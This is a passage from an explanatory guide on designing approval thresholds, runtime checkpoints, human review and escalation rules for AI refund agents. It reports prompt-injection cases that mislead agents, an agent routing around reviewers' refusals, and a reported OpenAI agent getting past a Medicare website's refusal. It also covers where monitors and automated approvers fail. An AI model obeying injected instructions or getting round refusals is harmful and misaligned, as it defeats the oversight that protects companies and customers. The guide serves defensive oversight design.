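| Reviewer who phones the warehouse | 1% | 0.9 | €5 | about €560 |
| Ordinary reviewer, claims with only a photo as proof | 5% | 0.5 | €2 | €80 |
| Ordinary reviewer, items the warehouse has scanned in | 0.2% | 0.5 | €2 | €2,000 |
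| Automated comparison with delivery records | 1% | 0.3 | €0.02 | about €7 |

The same reviewer should start checking refunds at €80 for one kind of claim and €2,000 for another, because a single threshold wastes time on safe claims and lets doubtful ones through.

Sometimes no affordable check is good enough, and the agent should not be able to act at all. Suppose the retailer considers giving its agents a tool for changing customers' bank details, which would save €3 of staff time per request. If one change in 100 is fraudulent and costs €2,000, the expected loss is €20 per request. A reviewer who catches half of the frauds brings this down to €10 but adds €2 for the review. With the weak reviewer the total is about €19. None of these is worth paying to save €3, which supports the ban already in the mandate. (Staff who make the changes will also make mistakes, so the ban helps only if they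 do better, for instance by calling the customer back on a number already on file.)

### Where the calculation fails

The formula uses averages, so it can understate the risk of a rare loss large enough to bankrupt the company. If the refund agents could also delete the retailer's order records, at a loss of €10 million and with a one in ten million chance per case, the expected loss would be €1 per case. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would save 50 cents per case and cost €2, so under the formula nobody should check. But over a year the agents handle about 1.46 million cases, which makes the chance of at least one deletion roughly one in seven, and reviewing every case would only halve that chance.

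When an action could put the company out of business or seriously injure someone, the manager should judge it by its worst possible result instead of the average. If that result is intolerable and a reviewer could miss it, the manager should prohibit the action outright, and engineers should remove the tool or permission that makes it possible.

The formula also assumes that the manager knows p, which is rarely true of a new agent. The manager can instead work out how high p would have to be for a review to pay for itself. For a €100 refund, this is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. The manager can therefore set the line at €100 without knowing the exact error rate, as long as they suspect it could be as high as 4%. A line this low can cost more than it saves. If 200 requests a day fall between €100 and €400, with an average of €200, and the true error rate is 1%, the retailer spends €400 a day on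 reviews that save about €200. That may be reasonable for a few weeks, until staff have checked enough cases to justify a higher line.

The average p can also be low when the agents are nearly always wrong about one group of cases. If fraudsters discover that the agents accept any photograph of a broken plate, p for the fraudsters' claims is close to 100% while the average stays at 1%.

When a company has no basis for any estimate, refusing is the sensible default. rfxn's tool denies any command that it does not recognise. Similarly, JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted account access for agents that customers bring from outside, according to The Business Times' opinion column *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* A bank often cannot tell whose instructions an outside agent is following, or within what limits, and the column notes that an agent could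 make thousands of transactions overnight. The column treats the restrictions as a way to gain time, which seems right, since a bank that blocks agents because it lacks this information should lift the ban once it has it.

Splitting a large refund into smaller requests can also avoid review. A customer who wants €380 back can make four claims of €95. An agent might do the same without intending to deceive, if it refunds a large order one item at a time. To catch this, the payment system has to add up refunds by order, customer and card over a period, and apply the threshold to the total. Someone with several accounts can still get around this, so the automated checks should also look for shared addresses and cards.

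The formula judges each action separately, which is its most serious weakness for a company with thousands of similar cases. Suppose a faulty instruction makes the agents refund a €5 delivery charge to everyone who writes in. No single refund comes near a threshold, but the errors all have the same cause, so they add up instead of averaging out. At 4,000 refunds a day, they cost the company €20,000 daily.

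A daily limit on total payouts caps this kind of loss. If M is the most the company can afford to lose to one fault and t is the number of days it would take to notice, the agents should pay out no more than M ÷ t a day. If M is €300,000 and t is two days, the limit is €150,000 a day, as in the retailer's mandate. If better figures let the manager notice a fault within a day, the retailer could either raise the limit or keep it and halve its worst loss.

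Even so, a limit on total refunds would miss the delivery-charge fault. If the agents normally pay out €120,000 a day, another €20,000 still fits under the limit. The retailer therefore also needs a smaller limit for each refund reason. Suppose delivery-charge refunds normally come to €2,000 a day and the payment system stops them at €4,000. If requests arrive evenly, the faulty instruction would hit that limit in just under five hours. These limits will occasionally cause false alarms. Returns will legitimately exceed the usual totals after Christmas, so the owner should raise the limits beforehand, for a fixed number of days, instead of switching them off in a hurry.

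### Checking each action as it happens

A €100 threshold treats every €85 refund alike, even though some are far more doubtful than others. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper on judging each action separately, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" is the moment when the agent acts, as opposed to testing before it goes live or auditing afterwards. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight companies that helped develop SAFR, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

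SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that it neither sets out what supervisors expect of banks nor anticipates future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, a forecast based on earlier MAS frameworks for AI, which also began as voluntary work with industry. According to PYMNTS, MAS has confirmed that agents fall within its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising in August. A retailer outside banking can treat SAFR as a design to borrow from.

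The design puts a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its parts. The following example applies the check to an invented €85 refund for headphones.

1. **The agent declares the action.** It fills in a structured record, the "governance envelope", with what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it proposes to refund €85 because one side of the headphones is silent, and it attaches the order and the customer's photo.
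2. **The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity.** It compares the agent with its entry in a register before it evaluates anything else.
3. **It retrieves the controls that apply.** These come from company policy, regulation, product rules and the user's mandate. For the headphones they include the €100 limit and the day's total so far.
4. **A "disposition engine" chooses an outcome.** The action goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for monitoring, waits for a person, or fails.
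5. **An audit log records the decision.** The system can add entries to the log but not rewrite them, and any tampering leaves traces.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) distinguishes generic controls, such as spending limits, from AI-specific controls, such as whether the evidence is good enough, which often produce a probability instead of a yes or no. It also lists five factors that the engine takes into account: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. All but regulatory sensitivity closely match the features that raise p or L in the formula.

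AWS offers a simpler scheme that sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead and an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS has no separate tier for denial, but its automated filter denies some actions. The table matches AWS's tiers to SAFR's four outcomes and shows how the same €85 refund could end in any of them.

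| SAFR outcome | What happens | Nearest AWS tier | When the €85 refund would end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The agent acts | Autonomous | The warehouse has scanned in the headphones |
| Observe | The agent acts, and the system flags the action for monitoring | Notify | The model is new and few customers have returned it |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | Approve | It is the customer's fourth claim this month |
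| Deny | The system blocks the action | None | The retailer has already refunded the headphones |

SAFR's "escalate" covers both routine approval and passing a case to a specialist, so a company that adopts the word should state which it means. "Observe" and "notify" also need care, because watching an action helps only if someone can still reverse it. An irreversible payment with a flag on it is still irreversible.

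In practice, the schemes differ more in how much work they take to set up. AWS's tiers need a list of actions and someone to sort them. SAFR's test for anomalies needs a reliable picture of normal behaviour, and Boksic argues that many institutions lack the records to build one. He works for Treblle, which sells software for collecting such records, but his point about anomalies still holds. AWS also recommends its own products at nearly every step. The refund department could sensibly start with tiers for each kind of action, with a few conditions that depend on the case, such as the customer's recent claims. Fintech News Singapore notes that SAFR's checkpoint can also work as a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests to other systems, so a company can add it later without rebuilding the agent.

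AWS also advises setting a time limit for approvals, after which the system sends the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. For a refund, the safe default is to hold the money and tell the customer about the delay. If the system instead pays whenever nobody answers, refunds above the threshold will go out without review on the busiest days.

If a checkpoint relies on the agent's own account, a fraudster can get past it by hiding instructions in a message that lead the agent to declare false evidence. The envelope may still look consistent. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges this weakness. To address it, the checkpoint needs to look up the important facts itself, much as the retailer's payment system checks for an earlier refund without asking the agent.

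Automated checks do not replace the written mandate either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot inspect the limits a runtime system enforces unless the company also publishes what the agent may do. It also argues that published limits are only a description unless they are enforced.

So far, the case for SAFR rests on its reasoning. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, companies have applied it to routine payments, reviews of wealth-management documents and drafts for clients, but a list of uses is not evidence of how many bad payments the checks stopped or how many good ones they delayed. According to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in November 2026 that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls. MAS plans to test agents with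 digital money in a sandbox (a controlled trial), which could provide better evidence.

### An approval table for the retailer

The table below applies this to the refund agents, using invented figures. It keeps the mandate's €100 approval threshold for most refunds because the agents are new and p is uncertain, but it is stricter in several places. Some smaller refunds now need approval, including those above €80 with only a photo as proof and the first 200 for a new type of product. The agents could previously refuse any claim, but refusing one above €100 now needs approval too, since a wrong refusal costs the customer as much as a wrong payment costs the company. Above €1,000, the warehouse must also confirm that it has the item, because a quick look by a reviewer is not enough.

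| Action or event | Main reason for the tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order, or tell a customer where a refund is | Little to lose, and easy to correct | The agent acts alone |
| Refund up to €100, item scanned in at the warehouse | Small loss and low chance of error | The agent acts alone after an automated check for earlier refunds |
| Refund up to €100, only a photo as proof | Small loss but higher chance of error | The system flags the refund and holds it until 6 p.m., and staff can cancel it; above €80 it waits for approval |
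| Refund above €100 | Larger loss, uncertain error rate | A staff member approves |
| Refund above €1,000 | A weak review would miss too much | A staff member approves after the warehouse confirms that it has the item |
| Refunds above €100 in total on one order, or €250 to one customer in 30 days | Someone may be splitting a claim | A staff member approves the next refund |
| Refuse a claim up to €100 | The loss falls on the customer, who can contest it | The agent acts alone and explains how to reach a person; staff check a sample |
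| Refuse a claim above €100 | Larger loss to the customer | A staff member approves |
| First 200 refunds for a new type of product | No record to judge by | A staff member approves |
| Mention of injury or fire, suspected fraud, conflicting records | The refund may be the smallest part of the problem | The agent passes the case to someone with the authority to deal with it |
| Refunds for one reason reach twice their usual daily total | One fault may be repeating | The system stops refunds for that reason and alerts the owner |
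| All refunds reach €150,000 in a day | Limit on the worst loss | The system stops all refunds and alerts the owner |
| Change bank details or close an account | No affordable check is good enough | Prohibited; the agents have no tool for it |
| Promise compensation | Nobody can recall the promise | Prohibited; a filter and a daily sample check the replies |
| Change a reply template or the agents' instructions | One error would reach thousands of customers | Prohibited; the agents have no permission to edit them |
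| Anything else | Nobody has assessed it | The system denies it and tells the owner |

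## Making approval a real check

The approval table sends some refunds to a staff member, which helps only if that person notices the bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people notice bad requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it used to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic was about to give most of those decisions to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions.

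Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the request, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode did equally well however long the session had lasted.

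Anthropic's records of ordinary Claude Code use seem to show the same pattern. Users approve 97% of requests for a single step but reject 39% of the plans presented for approval. Many also choose not to be asked at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Plans and single steps

A plan usually comes before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and concerns the goal, which the user understands better than anyone. It is easy to reject because there is nothing to undo. A request to approve a single step interrupts the work, often consists of a technical command, and resembles dozens the user has already approved. At the retailer, a supervisor would probably have an opinion about a plan to refund, without asking for proof, everyone whose parcel was on a delayed lorry, but is unlikely to have one about the 214th payment that follows.

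The gap may have other explanations, though. Most single steps are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 3% refusal rate would be the right rate if 3% of the requests were bad. Rejecting a plan may only mean "change the second part", which is normal drafting rather than a safety objection. The 97% approval rate also doesn't count the times people step in without being asked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

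According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but an agent can depart from its plan. The supervisor who agrees to the lorry refunds should therefore approve a list of orders and a total, and the payment system should reject payments for any other order or beyond that total.

### How far to trust the figures

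Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and had built the automated check that did so well. The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. People guarding their own work might check commands more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused.

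Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may include more people who click quickly.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the ranking could be reversed across all sessions. For example, if the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (both figures are invented),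 flagged sessions with such harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with the same design, but two smaller studies addressed a similar question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

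| Experiment | Who reviewed | Bad requests each person saw | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1, in sessions that could pass 50 requests | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary approval prompt | 20 people | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The 13.6% figure therefore doesn't hold in every setting. The experiments differ in too many ways to say what causes the spread, but the share of bad requests plausibly contributes. Someone who sees a bad request half the time has a reason to keep looking. A refund reviewer, who sees perhaps one bad request in 100, is closer to Anthropic's testers in this respect. However, some of Yan's participants may have wanted the lounge pass, whereas nobody wants a destructive command.

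Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, long predates AI agents. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot to deal with at once. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the bias is a predictable response to reliable systems. If a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output feels irrational, and a colleague who keeps doubting looks like an obstacle.

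*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Surveys at least reach people doing their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, so actual review may be worse than these figures suggest.

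### What helps a reviewer notice

The obvious remedy seems to be asking people for approval less often, because too many requests lead them to turn the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough to make approval a real check. For one group, a model first let through eight harmless actions, so people answered 10 requests instead of 18. They spent less time but stopped 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than people who answered all 18. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they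 were asked about. All the groups felt about equally in control. The simulated day took only a couple of minutes to supervise, so the experiment can't show whether fewer requests help over an eight-hour shift.

A manager can also have each decision cover more. In IMDA's case study of Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for a whole session. The retailer could show a reviewer all of one customer's open claims together, which would expose someone who has split a €380 claim into four.

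If Hossain and colleagues' results hold up, what reviewers see matters more than how often they are asked to approve something. In one of their cases, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only the last step.

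One study tested four approval screens, each with 20 people. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a full history lowered it to 32.5%. The last screen combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Approvals of unsafe requests fell to 24.2%, though this last drop is small enough to be chance. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the last screen raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and slightly lowered approvals of good requests, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

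A poor approval screen for a refund shows "Refund €380. Approve?" A better one shows that the policy allows 30 days, that the parcel arrived 47 days ago, and that the payment would bring this customer's refunds to €610 this month. These facts should come from the order system, not from the agent's description of the case. Hossain and colleagues' design also takes its evidence from a separate recorder.

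More checking doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed more as on the tasks where they missed less. A refund approval screen should therefore show the reviewer the fact most likely to expose a false claim. If a customer claims to have returned a 12-kilogram television, the screen should show the weight the courier recorded.

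None of these experiments tested whether showing reviewers alternatives helps. It may help because a refusal alone can be ambiguous. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after he or she refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating "not this action" from "not this approach". A refund reviewer who has a slight doubt but can only "approve" or "refuse" must either pay or turn down a customer who may be honest. Other buttons could let the reviewer ask for proof, offer a replacement or pass the case to a specialist.

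All of this takes time to read. A developer with three hours to deliver some work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." If the retailer doubles the reading on each screen and leaves the queue as long as before, reviewers will skim. (How many cases one person can handle is a calculation of its own.)

Reviewers must also be free to refuse. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says that nobody will press the red button if there is a penalty for it. This is his judgement and was not measured, but such a penalty is easy to create by accident. If a refusal needs a written note and an approval needs one click, a reviewer with an hourly target loses time with every refusal. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk actions whether the reviewer approves or refuses, so that refusing no longer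 takes extra work.

Mondaq's commentary dismisses memos that tell people to "review carefully" as theatre. Training people about specific faults is more promising. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches its users that the agents can misread unusual career paths. IMDA gives no figures on whether recruiters catch more errors after this training.

The retailer can also copy a method from Anthropic's experiment by planting a bad request and seeing whether anyone stops it. Staff take a real claim, change one fact so that it breaks the policy, and mark it in the payment system so that approving it pays nobody and sends no message. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist and learn the result of each one straight after deciding. The cases have to vary, or people will learn to recognise them.

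Planted cases let a manager measure the catch rate, which ordinary records can't show because nobody knows which errors the reviewers missed. They may also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests more common. If 1% of 1,000 requests are wrong, planting 20 more raises the share that should be refused to about 3%. It is uncertain whether the effect would last for months, since Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command each. Mondaq's commentary recommends two similar measures, audits designed to catch the agent out and random samples that bypass the normal queue, but this advice is again based on judgement.

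### What an automated approver catches and misses

An automated approver doesn't get tired and can check every action in moments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, then a slower step reasons about whatever the filter stopped. The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Across 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

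It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A refund approver could make the same mistake by treating a supervisor's note to "sort this out for her" as authorisation for a €900 payment.

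Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also found gaps in auto mode by attacking it with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary work, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in normal use.

A deeper problem is that many automated approvers judge an action by its wording, without seeing its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes only disposable files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file it relies on is different. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way. With six existing systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, first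 runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention. They included auto mode among the six but ran it with a different company's model as the approver, so their result does not measure Anthropic's product. The lesson still applies to refunds. A request to refund a returned television reads the same whether the parcel contained a television or a brick, so the approver has to check the warehouse record. The retailer also cannot make a trial payment and then take it back, the way Caper tries out and reverses changes to files.

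Anthropic went ahead, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the default on every plan. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though it had just found that people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Its earlier account explains this advice better than the August one does. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who skips all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August testers represent people who click through approval prompts.

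In the experiment, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks together would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Having a person review production changes is worthwhile only if the reviewer has few of them to consider, time to examine each one, and knowledge that the software lacks, such as that the finance department is closing its books that evening.

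For the same reason, the retailer shouldn't have a person recheck everything the automated approver accepts. If 1% of requests are wrong and the approver removes 89% of those, about one in 900 of the rest will be wrong, and hardly anyone stays alert for errors that rare. Reviewers should get the claims the approver is unsure about and the few that are very large. The retailer should give the approver planted cases too, because a fraudster who finds a gap in it can keep using it. It should also guard access to the approver's rules as carefully as access to the agents' instructions.

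### Telling when approval has become a formality

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's pattern differs sharply from the others'. A low override rate or a short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but neither proves it.

Suppose the retailer has two reviewers, Mara and Jonas. The system assigns requests to them at random, and about 1% of requests are wrong, based on earlier checks of a sample. The manager adds 20 planted cases to each reviewer's queue. All the figures are invented.

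| Over four weeks | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real requests refused or changed | 24 | 4 |
| Median time per decision | 2 min 50 s | 9 s |
| Opened the order record | 96% | 12% |
| Planted cases stopped | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On most dashboards Jonas would look like the better employee. His queue is empty and his customers get their money sooner.

The override rate becomes informative once the manager sets it beside the error rate. Let r be the share of requests a reviewer refuses. As before, p is the share that are wrong, q is the catch rate, and f is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

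r = q × p + f × (1 − p)

Since the last term can't be negative, q is at most r ÷ p. Jonas refuses 0.4% of requests and about 1% are wrong, so he catches at most about 40% of the errors, even if all four of his refusals were right. If the agents improved until only 0.2% of requests were wrong, the same four refusals would not be a concern.

A high override rate is weaker evidence of careful review than results on the planted cases. Mara's 24 refusals are consistent with careful work, but someone who refused 24 requests at random would produce the same number and catch almost nothing. Reviewers who know that the manager watches override rates and review times can also refuse a few claims for show or leave a screen open without reading it, while results on the planted cases are harder to fake.

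Mara stopped 70% of her 20 cases and Jonas stopped 15% of his 20. With so few cases, Mara's true rate could plausibly lie between 46% and 88%, and Jonas's between 3% and 38%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% from one who catches 60%. The manager needs roughly 100 cases to measure one reviewer's rate to within about 10 percentage points.

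Suppose also that all three of Jonas's catches came in the first half of his shifts, when he saw half of the planted cases. Fatigue could explain this, but chance alone would produce the same pattern about one time in ten. The manager should pool results from the whole department before changing the length of shifts.

Before blaming Jonas, the manager should sit beside him for an hour. The order record may take 40 seconds to load, he may also be answering the phone, or a supervisor may have criticised him last spring for refusing a claim that turned out to be genuine. If another person in the same seat soon produces the same figures, the problem is the job. Meanwhile, the larger claims should go to Mara, and someone should recheck the largest refunds Jonas approved. If he also catches 15% of the real wrong requests, he approved eight or nine of the ten or so in his queue.

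## Writing escalation rules

Even a careful reviewer like Mara will sometimes be the wrong person to decide a case, as with the refund for the heater that caught fire. The company has to decide in advance which cases to escalate and to whom, because staff with a full queue will not make that choice well on the spot.

### The parts of a rule

An escalation rule needs a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a recipient, who takes over the case. It must also specify what information the recipient gets, how long they have to answer, and what happens if they don't. "Pass serious complaints to a supervisor" leaves nearly all of this unclear. Two people will disagree about what is serious, the supervisor may be on holiday, and nobody knows how long to wait.

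The recipient must have the power or the knowledge that the case requires, which is why "a human" is not a good enough entry.

AWS recommends that a request for review describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the action's impact and what the agent has done so far. A refund case should also include the customer's own words, since an agent's summary might leave out a detail such as the smoke. The agent's reasoning should come last, because it will repeat any mistake the agent made in reading the order, and a recipient who sees it first may accept that mistake.

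The time a reviewer has to respond should depend on how quickly the harm grows. An agent can wait a day for an answer about a missing parcel, but not about a fire. Without a time limit, the agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who isn't there.

Silence must never count as consent for an action that nobody can undo. A missing answer doesn't show whether the reviewer agrees or is ill, overloaded or unaware of the request. Reviewers are most likely to miss a deadline when the queue is longest, and a fraudster could create a long queue by sending several hundred claims at once.

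The retailer's 6 p.m. hold is consistent with this rule. When the company signed the mandate, it consented to the agents paying small refunds alone, but not refunds above the threshold. The hold lets staff withdraw that consent for small refunds with only a photo as proof, which go out at six unless someone cancels them.

Silence shouldn't count as a refusal either, since the customer would lose their money because a reviewer was ill. Waiting can also cause harm, because the shop keeps selling the heater if nobody answers the message about it. The fallback in that case should be a step that limits the harm and is easy to reverse, such as taking the heater off the website until someone has looked into it.

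### Triggers and how they misfire

Every trigger will sometimes escalate cases that don't need it and miss some that do. Missed cases can cost more than needless escalations, though they don't appear in any budget. Needless escalations are still expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Pan works for a vendor and the figure concerns one kind of agent, but his advice that every escalation should have a clear purpose is sound.

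**Value.** A high value is a good reason to ask for approval but often a poor reason to escalate. A €1,400 fridge that the warehouse has scanned in needs someone's approval but no special knowledge. The heater case needs escalating even though the heater may have cost only €30. Value is useful as an escalation trigger mainly when the sum exceeds what the first reviewer may approve.

**Low confidence.** The agent escalates a case when it is unsure of the answer. This rule can work when the agent recognises its own doubt, but it never catches a confident error. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that older AI systems often gave an uncertainty estimate with their recommendations, whereas generative AI produces wrong answers that look just like right ones to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

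Suppose 80 of the retailer's 4,000 daily decisions are wrong, and the agents flag 200 cases as uncertain, of which 30 would have been wrong. The trigger is useful, because 15% of the flagged cases contain an error, compared with 2% of all decisions. But it misses the other 50 errors, which are among the 3,800 decisions the agents made with confidence. If the agents flagged more cases, staff would have to read many good decisions to find each bad one. The retailer also needs checks that don't depend on the agents' doubts, such as a comparison with warehouse records and a random sample of confident decisions. If the sample shows that the agents are wrong as often when "95% sure" as when "70% sure", the manager should drop the trigger.

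An agent's instructions can conflict, as when the returns policy allows 30 days but a Christmas advertisement promised 60. The agent may not notice the conflict, or it may follow whichever text it read last. It may also see a conflict where there is none, if a customer writes "your policy now requires you to refund me in full" and the agent treats this as an instruction. The agent's mandate should therefore rank the sources of instructions, exclude anything a customer writes, and have the agent escalate only the conflicts that the ranking doesn't settle.

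**Repeated failure.** The agent hands over the case after two failed attempts to get a delivery record, much as Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. A ten-minute outage in the courier's system can send hundreds of cases to staff at once, so the escalation system should group failures that have the same cause. It should also count attempts per case, because an agent that changes its method slightly each time can avoid the trigger if every variation counts as a first attempt.

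**Missing permission.** An agent should stop and ask when another system refuses it something. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines when a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, refused it some information. The agent found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer." The system that refuses the action should send the alert, because an agent looking for another route is unlikely to report itself.

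An agent can sometimes respond to a refusal without involving a person. When Cursor's automatic reviewer blocks an action by its coding agent, the agent receives an explanation, and Cursor says it can often continue in a narrower, safer way. According to Cursor's early figures, only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Cursor doesn't say in how many of the others the agent found a harmful route that the reviewer missed. The retailer could allow one further attempt, subject to the same check, and escalate after a second refusal. Whoever receives the case should complete that one task themselves rather than give the agent a permanent new permission, which would change its mandate to clear one customer's case.

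An agent told to escalate unfamiliar cases may treat an oddly worded complaint about a late parcel as new, or treat a new fraud as ordinary because the fraudster has copied the wording of honest claims. It helps to define "unfamiliar" by facts the company already records, such as a product it has sold for less than 90 days or a country it has not shipped to before.

Escalating when a customer asks for a human can catch an error the agent is confident about, because the customer knows whether the television arrived broken, whatever the agent believes. The agent therefore shouldn't try to talk the customer out of asking, though it may ask one question to find the right person. But some customers ask before they have described the problem, some discover that asking gets them a refund, and others never learn that they can ask.

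### Which problems should rise

Economists had a theory of escalation long before AI agents. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) starts from the difficulty of finding out who knows how to solve a problem. Teaching everyone everything would be wasteful, so production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn the rarer and harder ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

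The reasoning comes down to a comparison of costs. Suppose the retailer needs K euros a day to write, test and maintain the instructions for one type of case. There are N such cases a day, and each one that goes to a specialist costs h euros of the specialist's time. If agents and specialists would decide these cases equally well, the retailer should teach the agents when

N × h > K, or N > K ÷ h

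If K is €10 and h is €4, instructions save money for any type of case that comes up more than 2.5 times a day. If disputes about customs charges come up only twice a month, they should go to a specialist, even when they are simple.

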